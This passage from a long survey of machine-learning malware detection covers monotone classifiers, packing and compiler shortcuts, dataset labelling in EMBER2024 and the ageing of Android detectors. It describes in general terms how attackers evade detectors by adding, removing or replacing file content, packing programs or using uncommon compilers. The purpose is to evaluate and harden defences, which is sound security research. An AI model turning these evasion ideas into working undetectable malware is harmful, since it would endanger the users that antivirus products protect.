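Accuracy fell by only four or five points, but the share of malware that MalConv missed rose from 2.8% to 11.2%, and the share that the other malware detector missed rose from 1.3% to 11.5%. The published precision and recall also imply that both versions of MalConv flagged roughly 9% of harmless files, far too many for a commercial product. The loss could be different at a more realistic threshold that flagged fewer harmless files.

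The constrained detectors did much better under attack. Added content got 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files past the ordinary MalConv, but only 0.6% past the non-negative version. It got every file past the ordinary byte-sequence detector and every message past the ordinary spam filters, but nothing past their non-negative versions. Lowd and Meek had found that only frequent retraining was effective against added words, whereas this defence works without knowing in advance which words the spammer will choose.

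The 0.6% should have been zero, and Fleshman and colleagues traced the failures to the padding that MalConv uses to bring short files up to a fixed length. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than harmless ones, so the network had probably learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. Adding content to a file displaced some of the padding and removed that sign. The guarantee did not apply because this lowered one of the network's inputs. Training the network to ignore padding would prevent these failures.

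According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), three later studies found that added content could still defeat the non-negative MalConv. *Mal2GCN* applies the same constraint to a network that takes as input a map of which functions in a program call one another. The network fully resisted added code only when both of its parts were constrained.

### Choosing features that attackers can only increase

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) first narrowed 13 categories of features to eight. For each category, they asked which changes an attacker could easily make without breaking the malware. They kept the library functions that a program imports, for example, because an attacker can easily import extra ones but may need the existing ones. They dropped the network addresses it contacts because an attacker can simply use different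 ones.

They also used some evidence of harmlessness. A valid digital signature from a well-known software company suggests that a program is safe, so they used the absence of such a signature as a feature. An attacker can easily remove a signature, but that can only raise the program's malware score, and the attacker will struggle to obtain one. They accepted only established signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This rule excludes certificates obtained through fake companies, but not a trusted company's own certificate used by an attacker.

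Incer and colleagues trained on older scans and tested on newer ones, at five dates between 2013 and 2014. On average, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a 0.9% false positive rate. The monotone classifier with the reduced features caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The study treats this difference of about 13 points as the detection lost in exchange for security, but the classifiers differed in both their features and the monotone constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

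Flagging a file when either classifier detects malware recovers most of the loss. One such pair caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. In that pair, the monotone classifier caught 56% of malware, and an attacker could not hide those files from it by adding content. An attacker could still hide the 17% that only the other classifier caught. The monotone classifier caught less than its usual 62% because both classifiers needed stricter thresholds to keep their combined false positive rate low.

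Microsoft similarly runs monotone models alongside its ordinary ones. It added the first to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, before the Cylance bypass became public. The monotone models detect less malware overall but catch some that harmless-looking features hide from the others. Microsoft said that one of them was the only model to block malware on about 200,000 devices a month, though it did not publish a false positive rate. Its models ignore digital signatures because criminals have tricked certificate authorities into issuing trusted certificates.

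The same constraint can apply to a program's behavior as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes models that read a log of that behavior. Each new line can only raise the estimated probability of malware, so later harmless activity cannot offset an earlier harmful act.

### Why removal and replacement still work

Monotonicity gives no protection once a feature's value falls. Suppose the invented malware gets its total of +6 from three suspicious features worth +2 each. If the attacker rewrites the code to remove two of them, the total drops to +2, the score drops to 0.88, and the file passes. Replacing one feature with another lowers one value and raises another, so neither *x* ≤ *x′* nor *x′* ≤ *x* holds, and a monotone classifier may give the new file a lower score.

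The header changes that fooled MalConv replaced existing content, so a ban on negative weights might not have stopped them. Packing, which hides a file's contents, can also remove features, and Fleshman and colleagues did not test it. They argue that the defence is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to make changes that take more work. This argument is most convincing when the attackers are criminals who buy finished malware and have no source code to rewrite.

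*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) extends the idea to some replacements. If an attacker can swap one system function for an equivalent, the count of either function can fall, but their combined count stays the same, so a monotone classifier can safely use it. The paper's system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of modified malware. It can guarantee its verdicts only against the kinds of change in those examples, and only if each kind always shifts the features by the same amount.

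They also prove that a detector is robust if the attacker's permitted changes never lower its features and its classifier is monotone. They show that every robust detector can take this form, but this second result is of limited use because the single feature could be a robust detector's own score. Finding good features remains the difficult part.

Proportions are poor features for detecting malware because an attacker can lower them without removing anything from the file. For example, EMBER, a widely used set of thousands of features for Windows programs, includes the share of a file's bytes that have each value, and adding bytes with other values lowers that share. Gimenez and colleagues instead picked 40 features that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in the file.

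### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Some other certified defences use randomised smoothing. They classify many randomly altered copies of a file and take the majority verdict. A large enough majority guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the file can reverse that verdict. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a smoothed classifier with an ordinary one on clean files and on files with synthetic noise, but random noise is easier to withstand than content chosen by an attacker. Gimenez and colleagues also object that malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, because victims never look at the file's contents.

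*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains why added content remains a problem for current Android detectors. Many of these detectors list an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, and feed the list to a neural network. The network's first layer converts each feature into a set of numbers and adds the sets together, so features from harmless apps can cancel out the effect of suspicious ones. Herzog and colleagues cite earlier work in which transplanting code from harmless apps produced an undetected version of every malicious app tested.

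Their alternative, MalSets, keeps the largest value instead of the sum:

*rⱼ* = the largest value of *φⱼ*(*s*) among all features *s* in the app

score = *g*(*r*₁, *r*₂, …), where *g* is monotone

A neural network, *φ*, turns the text of each feature into a list of numbers, and *rⱼ* is the highest value in position *j* across all features. If those values are +2, +2, +2 and −7, their sum is −1, but their maximum is +2 with or without the −7. Adding a feature cannot lower a maximum, so it cannot lower the final score.

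The study uses 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, with a 30-month test period. None of five families of attack got malware past MalSets, and it kept the highest F1 of all the detectors under attack. The failure of the attacks largely follows from the design, since they only added content to malware that the detector had already caught. Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or disguise code. Their more surprising claim is that MalSets also matched the best detectors without an attack, which earlier monotone detectors had failed to do.

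Part of the reason may be that MalSets can process any feature's text, whereas the usual list of 10,000 features covers only 28% of the items in a typical app. A harmless app that contains all of a malicious app's features must still score at least as high as the malicious one, but this should happen less often when the detector uses every item.

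## Packed programs and rare programming languages

Packing hides most of a program's contents from static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Many engines rely on static analysis because running every file takes too much time and computing power. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a short unpacking routine. When someone opens the packed file, the routine restores the original code in memory and starts it. Static analysis of the packed file shows the unpacking routine, some headers and a large block of scrambled data.

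Malware authors use packers to avoid detection, but honest developers also use them to prevent copying and licence abuse. In three years of data from a security company, about 75% of malware and up to 50% of harmless programs were packed (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020, *When Malware is Packin' Heat*).

With those shares, packing is weak evidence of harm. The formula for the four-word filter gives it a weight of ln(0.75/0.50) = +0.41. If a developer instead takes the harmless training examples from a source where only 5% of programs are packed, the weight rises to ln(0.75/0.05) = +2.71, which is enough on its own for a score of 0.94. As with "urgent", the whole difference comes from the choice of harmless examples.

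### What classifiers learned from packed files

Much of the evidence for this shortcut comes from the study by Aghakhani and colleagues. Vigna and Balzarotti, who both worked on that study, had already claimed in a 2018 talk of the same name, *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, that many leading antivirus products recognise only whether a program is packed.

The researchers collected 50,724 Windows programs, of which 33,681 were packed and malicious, 12,647 were packed and harmless, and 4,396 were unpacked and harmless. To control which packer each file used, they also packed copies of these programs with nine commercial or free packers and one they had written themselves. This produced 341,444 more files, many with two layers of packing because most of the originals were already packed. They then trained classifiers on 56,543 static features. The results below are for a random forest, but an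 SVM and MalConv showed similar trends.

Their first classifier learned from packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. It flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless programs and 23.40% of packed harmless ones, or about 2,960 false alarms. Packing matched the label perfectly in training, so the classifier could have flagged far more of the packed harmless programs. One likely reason it did not is that harmless and malicious programs in the collection tended to use different packers, so many packed harmless files did not resemble the packed malware. When both classes used the same nine packers, a classifier trained without packed harmless programs flagged 99.76% of them.

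Classifiers also learned to recognise individual packers. In one experiment, all the harmless training files used four of the packers and all the malware used the other five. In the test, the harmless files used the malware's five packers and the malware used the other four. Because the classifiers had learned almost nothing except which packers went with which label, their accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on the split. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

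In the test with nine shared packers, the false positive rate on packed programs fell from 99.76% to 16.03% as packed harmless programs replaced unpacked ones in the training data. But in the original collection, replacing all the unpacked examples raised the rate on unpacked programs from 3.18% to 16.24%, so a training set needs both packed and unpacked examples.

### Packers that were missing from training

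Packing can leave some useful evidence in a file. When every file in an experiment used the same packer, classifiers could not use the choice of packer to identify malware, yet they flagged only 4% to 10% of harmless programs and missed 3% to 9% of malware. Packers often leave parts of the original file readable, such as some headers, a record of the tools that built the program, or the names of a few system functions it uses.

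These remnants may have little to do with what a program does. One useful clue was the header of a cabinet file, a Windows format for compressed archives. The header appeared in about 39% of the harmless programs in the original collection and 4% of the malicious ones. Most of the packers preserved it, so the classifiers could use it as a sign of harmlessness without learning anything about a program's behaviour.

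Such clues are unreliable when a new packer removes them or when malware authors use packers of their own. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this in three ways:

| Training files | Test files | Harmless programs flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | Copies made with each of the nine packers | 43% to 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Copies made with eight packers | Copies made with the ninth | 5% to 83% | 2% to 5% |
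| Copies made with all nine packers | Packed programs from the original collection | 7% | 42% |

In the second test, six of the nine packers caused false positive rates below 18%, and the other three caused rates of 44%, 47% and 83%. The packer with the highest rate removed version information that the classifier had learned to rely on and that the other packers usually kept.

The third test is the most worrying because it most closely resembles training a classifier in a laboratory and then using it on real malware. The classifier was trained on nine packers in equal proportions and still missed about two in five malicious programs. Adding a few popular packers to the training data therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will detect malware packed with the custom packers that malware authors often prefer.

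The researchers' own packer encrypted the whole program, leaving little visible except its size and its entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. A classifier trained on these files still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly because the harmless programs in the collection were larger. Fleshman and colleagues had traced MalConv's use of padding to the same difference in size. When the researchers removed size and entropy and chose the other features again using a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

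### Commercial engines and later studies

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs from each packer to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Six products that used machine learning and static features flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs, depending on the product and packer.

The engines also missed between 9% and 34% of the malware. For every packer, each engine flagged malware and harmless programs at rates within two percentage points of each other, so the verdicts on these files gave almost no information about which ones were harmful.

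The false positive rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary users. The harmless files were repacked copies of existing programs, which few people would encounter, and repacking invalidates any digital signature that might have led an engine to classify the file as safe. Testing packed software as publishers release it would give a better estimate.

Later studies support the main finding, but the imbalance differs between datasets. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) still describes real-world training sets as containing substantially more packed malware, and warns that classifiers learn the packing instead of the program's behaviour. In the 200,000 files used for *ViPER* (2026), 76.20% of the malware and 73.08% of the harmless programs were packed, which would give packing a weight of only +0.04. Even with equal shares, a classifier could still learn a shortcut, because the two classes may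 use different packers.

Another possible fix is to unpack files before classifying them. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) describes two categories of malware that looked alike after the same packer processed them, and reports that unpacking helped recover the differences. Unpacking depends on identifying the packer correctly and reversing its changes, which custom packers make difficult.

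Adding more disguised files to the training data can make a detector worse on other files, as it did for unpacked programs in the 2020 study. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) found that models did substantially worse on a dataset with many obfuscated files, whose code is deliberately hard to read. Adding that dataset to the training data made the models worse on a third dataset.

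### Too few examples of a language

Training data may contain hardly any programs written in rare languages. The file a detector examines also depends on the compiler, the software that turns source code into an executable file. Two compilers can produce files with different layouts from the same source code, and some languages add thousands of supporting functions to even the simplest program.

Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, looked up 399,043 malicious Windows programs on VirusTotal. Detection was generally lower for programs written in less common languages or built with less common compilers, both when the files first appeared and in the latest scans. An uncommon compiler made more difference than an uncommon language.

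These programs also differed in what they did and who wrote them, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They wrote two simple, well-known kinds of malicious program in 39 languages, using 50 compilers or packaging tools, and made no attempt to disguise them. On average, about 6% of the engines on VirusTotal flagged the first kind and 21.7% the second. Roughly two-thirds of the 50 versions of the first program triggered fewer than five engines, and at least 13 triggered none. In one widely used language, changing only the compiler raised the number of engines that flagged the second program from 21 to 51.

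The main explanation for missed detections is that the same instructions and text can end up in very different forms. In some files, the malicious content was in one continuous block, while in others it was scattered or the researchers' search tool could not find it. Programs that did the same job had between 6 and 81,793 functions. The paper is less clear about complexity, which it links to low detection in one place and higher detection in another.

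This experiment is only indirect evidence about training data, because antivirus products also use signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. Apostolopoulos and colleagues blame much of the failure on overly strict signatures. They did not retrain a classifier with more examples from rare languages to measure how much detection would improve. They also examined only static detection, so a product that watches programs as they run might have stopped some of this malware.

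Some of the detections may have been right for the wrong reason. One alert named a language that the program did not use, and another was a generic label known to appear on harmless software. Testing harmless programs built with the same 50 tools would have shown how often the engines flagged programs because of the language itself.

### False alarms for honest developers

A programming language can be rare in the training data and still become strong evidence of malware. In an invented example, its standard supporting code appears in 50 of 10,000 malicious examples and 1 of 10,000 harmless ones. That code has a weight of ln(50) = +3.91, so any program containing it scores 0.98 on that feature alone. If the language appeared in neither class, its code would have no weight, and malware written in it could go undetected if the compiler had changed its other suspicious features.

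Developers who use Google's Go language have complained about such alarms for years. In *doc/faq*, Go's official FAQ, Pike describes them as common, especially on Windows, and almost always false. He attributes them to the structure of Go programs, which scanners encounter less often than programs in other languages. bcmills (2020) reported that antivirus software had blocked a test program on one of the Go project's build machines.

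In the support request *false positive when running go lang program*, a developer reports that Bitdefender blocked a program that only printed a greeting. An open-source developer wrote in Better Programming that users could not download new releases because their browsers blocked them. If users turned off the browser's check, Windows Defender deleted the file. In *Golang and virustotal*, Paolo C. (2022) worried that false positives would discourage people from using Go. Someone replied that they happened with every new release and that the project could do very little about them.

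These reports show that the harm is real, but not how common it is or what the engines learned. Products may treat any new file as suspicious if few customers have installed it, which would also explain the alarms after each release.

### What EMBER2024 changed

Better data collection could address both gaps. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the EMBER dataset with 3,238,315 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The dataset covers Windows, Android and Linux programs and PDF documents.

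For each of 64 weeks, the researchers selected equal numbers of malicious and harmless files of each type. This prevents a classifier from using the file type or week of collection as a shortcut. They also removed near-duplicates within each week so that one heavily repeated program would not dominate. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, so researchers can measure some of the effects of change over time.

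They waited before using antivirus verdicts to label files. They labeled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it. They discarded files in between. The delay also let them collect 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first, which they kept out of the training data and the ordinary test.

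A LightGBM classifier trained on all the file types caught 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test at a false positive rate of 1%. To measure performance on the initially missed malware, Joyce and colleagues combined those files with the harmless test files and calculated the PR AUC, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of malware in the test. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on one file type each, along with the scores for random guessing, calculated from the published counts.

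| File type | Ordinary test (guessing: 0.50) | Initially missed malware | Guessing level for missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.02 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.465 | 0.01 |
| Windows, .NET | 0.998 | 0.854 | 0.03 |
| Android | 0.988 | 0.237 | 0.01 |
| Linux | 0.993 | 0.601 | 0.11 |
| PDF | 0.993 | 0.784 | 0.12 |

Part of each drop comes from the smaller share of malware in the second test, which lowers precision. But AUC, which does not depend on that share, also fell for the classifier trained on all types, from 0.997 to 0.954. The chance of scoring a random malicious file below a random harmless one therefore rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. The Android result is harder to interpret, because the general classifier had a PR AUC of 0.76 on the same files.

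Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain why the initially missed malware is hard to detect. The general classifier had a PR AUC of 0.90 on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from training, compared with 0.57 on the initially missed malware.

EMBER2024 balances file types and dates but not packers, languages or compilers. Its packer labels cover only malicious files because they come from antivirus detections, so researchers cannot use them to check how many harmless files are packed. It also adds 88 features that record problems in reading a Windows file. Joyce and colleagues included them partly because packed malware often causes such problems, but packed harmless software may cause them too.

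The labels can also repeat the mistakes of existing products. In one of Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, more than ten products flagged 564 of 613 harmless Windows programs after packing. If those verdicts persisted, EMBER2024's rule would probably label the programs malicious. Some of Apostolopoulos and colleagues' malicious programs still went undetected after more than a year, so the same rule would label them harmless. Running each program and observing its behaviour, as Aghakhani and colleagues did, is a more independent check, but their original collection was less than 2% the size of EMBER2024.

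## Android malware detectors tested on apps from other stores and later years

Researchers can check Android detectors for shortcuts fairly easily, because public records often show where and when an app appeared. AndroZoo, the University of Luxembourg's app archive, held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources when Arp and colleagues used it, including Google Play (Android's official store) and several Chinese stores. For most apps, the archive also records how many antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged the file.

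Many researchers use that count to label an app harmless if no product flags it and malicious if, for instance, at least four or ten do. But the count is also related to the store the app comes from. An app drawn at random from AndroZoo has roughly an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while an app that at least ten products flag has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. Anyone who samples apps without regard to store will therefore tend to get harmless apps from one store and malware from others.

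### A detector that learned the store

Arp and colleagues measured the effect with two datasets that shared the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. Each also had 1,000 malicious apps, which came from two Chinese stores in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. They trained a linear SVM on each dataset, using two sets of features. DREBIN's features include the system functions an app calls and the web addresses in its code, while OPSEQS uses sequences of program instructions.

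| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| MCC | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.695 |

An SVM using DREBIN's features missed about 3.6% of malicious apps from Chinese stores and 15.4% of those from Google Play. Accuracy hardly changed because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

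The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Developers have more reason to include the link in apps sold through Google's store, but the link doesn't make an app safe. If, to use invented figures, 40% of the harmless apps and 4% of the malicious ones contained it, the formula for the four-word filter would give the address a weight of ln(0.04/0.40) = −2.30, enough to cancel a fairly strong sign of malware.

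The store may not explain the whole drop, because malware on Google Play has already got past Google's own checks and may be harder to detect anyway. A more direct test would be to train a detector on the first dataset and measure how much of the Google Play malware it misses.

Arp and colleagues also tried training and testing on one store at a time, to control for the apps' origin. DREBIN's F1 was 0.879 on Google Play, and on the two Chinese stores it was 0.838 (Anzhi) and 0.807 (AppChina). On a random sample from the whole archive it was 0.885, higher than on any single store, although the mixed sample should have been more varied. Controlling for origin therefore lowers apparent performance somewhat, and an operator who covers several stores needs enough malware samples from each.

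### What thirty security papers got wrong

In the review of 30 security papers described earlier, Arp and colleagues had two people assess each paper and a third settle disagreements. Four of the ten pitfalls they looked for directly concern training data: sampling bias, spurious correlations, inaccurate labels, and data snooping, where training uses information that would not be available in practice. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances found. All 49 of the papers' writers who answered a survey agreed that their own work might have at least one pitfall.

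Data snooping was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. Some researchers calculate TF-IDF weights on the whole collection before splitting it, which lets the test items influence the features. Others ignore dates, or discard items using information that a deployed detector would not have. For example, Android researchers often leave out apps that only a few antivirus products flag. Those apps are probably the hard cases, so a test without them is easier than real use.

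Arp and colleagues randomly swapped 9.7% of the labels in DREBIN's training data to study label errors. They report that F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.727 and recovered to 0.933 after software removed suspect examples. The exact figures are doubtful because the first F1 is higher than both the precision (0.900) and the recall (0.928) printed beside it, which is impossible if all three describe the same class. The software found 84% of the swapped labels and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the others. However, real label errors are less random, since antivirus products can all miss the same well-disguised app, and software that looks for inconsistent labels may miss it too.

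### Why a random split lets a detector train on the future

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code or behaviour. A random split of several years of apps usually puts some members of each family in the training data and others in the test data. The detector can then recognise a 2016 family in the test because it was trained on other members of that family, whereas a detector in real use would have no earlier examples of a new family.

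*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates scores, using 129,728 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It tested two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid models which system functions call one another. The table gives each detector's F1 when malware made up 10% of both the training and test data.

| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
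|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third arrangement lets a detector use a different shortcut, separating harmless apps from malware by age. If the harmless apps are newer, they can use Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Public email collections have the same fault.

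### How an unrealistic share of malware inflates scores

Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious range from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, but on data that was 86% malware.

Suppose a detector catches 60% of malware and flags 2% of harmless apps. In a test of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, it makes 60 correct detections and 18 false alarms, for a precision of 77% and an F1 of 0.67. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector makes 540 correct detections and 2 false alarms, which raises its precision to 99.6% and its F1 to 0.75.

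When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though all the training apps were older than the test apps. A detector that flagged every app in that test would score 0.95. Putting the apps in the correct date order therefore did not make the test a good measure of whether a detector can tell malware from safe apps.

Developers can choose the share of malware in the training data to suit their needs. When MaMaDroid trained on equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, the number of malicious apps it missed over two years of realistic testing fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

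### Rules for a fair test and a measure of decay

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the harmless and malicious apps come from the same dates. The training data should meet this condition too, to avoid teaching the detector to recognise an app's age.
3. The share of malware in the test data is close to the share in real use.

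They then calculate a score for each test period and combine the scores into the area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of (*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1))/2

Here *N* is the number of test periods and *f*(*k*) is the score in period *k*, usually F1. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. For F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so

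AUT = (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3 = 0.70

A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1. AUT does not show whether scores rose or fell over time. The same four scores in reverse order would also give 0.70, and so would a constant score of 0.7, so a buyer should ask for the monthly scores as well.

Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A deep-learning detector that used DREBIN's features scored highest, at 0.64, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that linear SVMs such as DREBIN rely too much on a few features that work well on the training data and later become obsolete.

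### Newer apps and stricter datasets

More recent studies confirm that detectors age, but disagree about how fast. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million AndroZoo apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014. LightGBM, the best of the four on apps from that period, had these average results:

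| Test apps | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 1.3% |

As the detector aged, it flagged fewer harmless apps but missed far more malware, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not notice the decline.

The decline was also uneven. F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, but was higher in 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. Haque and colleagues tried to collect equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, but malware was scarce in 2017 and from 2023 onwards. F1 falls when malware is scarcer even if the detector is equally good, so the class ratio probably explains part of those drops, though it cannot explain the fall in recall. *McNdroid* (2026), which trained detectors on apps from 2013, also found large losses that did not always grow with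 the gap in time.

Tests that follow all three TESSERACT conditions can still give different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*) compared two datasets that meet the conditions, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years. All five detectors tested scored higher on APIGraph. One possible reason is that at least 15 antivirus products had to flag an app for APIGraph to count it as malware, compared with 4 for Transcendent, which may have left only the malware that is easiest to recognise. Another is that APIGraph took its harmless apps from Google Play and its malware from VirusShare, a malware archive, so detectors could use an app's source as a shortcut, which the three conditions don't rule out.

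The dates assigned to apps can be wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date stored in an app's code, which attackers can alter and newer Android development tools remove by default. APIGraph used the date of an app's first submission to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues compared such submission dates with publication dates for about 430,000 Google Play apps and found that they corresponded poorly. For malware from 2023, the submission dates matched no better than random later dates. Chow and colleagues recommend using the store's publication date, and report that 95% of the datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

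*Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) used a dataset with carefully checked dates and a realistic 9:1 ratio of harmless apps to malware. But the harmless and malicious apps still came from different sources: the harmless apps were all from Google Play, while some of the malware was added from a separate malware archive because recent malware was scarce.

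Chow and colleagues built a stricter dataset, Hypercube, from Google Play alone. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) used a later release of Hypercube to test AURORA, their method for checking whether a detector's confidence remains trustworthy. They trained ten classifiers, and four combinations of a classifier with the rejection system Transcendent, on apps from 2021, then gave them 400 newly labelled apps a month. From July 2022 to December 2024, the detectors' average F1 scores ranged from 26.8% to 43.5%, and each one's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month.

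With the same number of monthly labels, the best scores on three older datasets were between 84.5% and 92.9%, with little or no decline. In Hypercube, detectors can't use the store an app came from as a clue to whether it is malicious. Hypercube also counts an app as malicious when as few as two antivirus products flag it, which brings in harder malware and probably more label errors. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores.

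*HYDRA* (2026) reports a far better result, an F1 of up to 95.83% on apps from 2022 to 2025. However, the test malware from 2024 came from only four families, and that from 2025 from only five. New members of a few known families are much easier to catch than new families.

### Natural change and deliberate evasion

Android apps change for many reasons unrelated to any particular detector. Google adds functions, developers adopt new libraries, and new malware families replace old ones. Some changes are evasion in a broad sense, such as when malware disguises the file listing its permissions. In deliberate evasion, an attacker alters a particular app to get it past a particular detector.

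Tests on apps from other stores and tests on apps from later years can expose the same shortcut. A detector that treats the address play.google.com as a sign of safety will do worse if malware authors move to Google Play, or if an attacker adds the address to an app distributed elsewhere.

Natural change and deliberate evasion need separate tests. A test for natural change uses later apps as they appeared, both harmless and malicious, in realistic proportions. It shows how many alarms and misses an operator can expect, but it could miss a weakness that no attacker has used yet. A test for evasion starts with malware that the detector already catches, alters it without changing its behaviour, and measures how much the detector then misses. It doesn't show how the detector will handle next year's harmless apps. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on apps newer than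 the training data, and separately measured evasion as the share of detected malware that an attacker got the detectors to label harmless.

The AURORA results illustrate why a detector's success on manipulated apps is poor evidence of its success on later apps, or the reverse. SecSVM and RAMDA were both designed to resist manipulation. On Hypercube's later apps, SecSVM had the lowest average F1 (26.8%) and the fastest decline, while RAMDA had the second-highest average F1 (41.5%).

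### Retraining and choosing which apps to label

The direct remedy for ageing is to retrain the detector on new apps, but someone has to label them. Active learning reduces this work by asking analysts to label only some apps, usually those whose scores are closest to the threshold. Pendlebury and colleagues compared how much work is required by active learning, full retraining and setting uncertain apps aside. The last two columns of the table give the AUT over 24 months.

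| Method | Apps labelled | Apps set aside | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label 1% a month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label 10% a month | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label 25% a month | 17,989 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label every app | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Set uncertain apps aside | 0 | 10,283 (DREBIN), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

By one estimate, an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps takes about 9 days of work over two years, labelling 10% takes 90 days, and labelling all of them takes 900. The first 709 labels gave DREBIN more than half of the possible improvement, and labelling beyond a quarter of the apps added nothing measurable.

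Antivirus verdicts can serve as free labels, but they take about a year to settle, so a company that retrains every month must either pay analysts to label apps or train on labels that may change. The experiment assumed that correct labels were available immediately, which makes retraining look better than it would be in practice. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

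DroidEvolver updates itself without newly labelled apps by retraining on its own verdicts, so it also learns from its own mistakes. *MARD* (2026) reports that DroidEvolver's recall fell from 78.38% in 2018 to 8.00% in 2021, when its F1 was 13.56%. *Moirae* (2026) reports an F1 of 60.23% for DroidEvolver in 2021. Both papers propose competing systems, and the gap between their figures suggests that the choice of data and set-up matters as much as the detector.

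Active learning also helped DREBIN much less on Hypercube than in the older test. With 400 labels a month, or about 12% of new apps, its average F1 was 30.4%. In the older test, labeling a similar share of apps gave an AUT of 0.80. Part of the reason may be that the detectors' uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors. The 400 apps a month with each detector's least certain predictions contained between 17% and 31% of its mistakes, compared with about 12% for 400 random apps, so analysts never saw most of the mistakes.

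### Declining to decide on unfamiliar apps

A detector can also decline to judge an app and pass it to an analyst. Transcendent, the system that *Transcending Transcend* (2020) introduced, adds this option to an existing classifier:

1. It keeps some labelled apps out of training and measures how unusual each one is for its class.
2. When the classifier labels a new app, Transcendent measures how unusual that app is for the predicted class.
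3. It calculates the app's credibility, which is the share of the held-back apps in that class that are at least as unusual.
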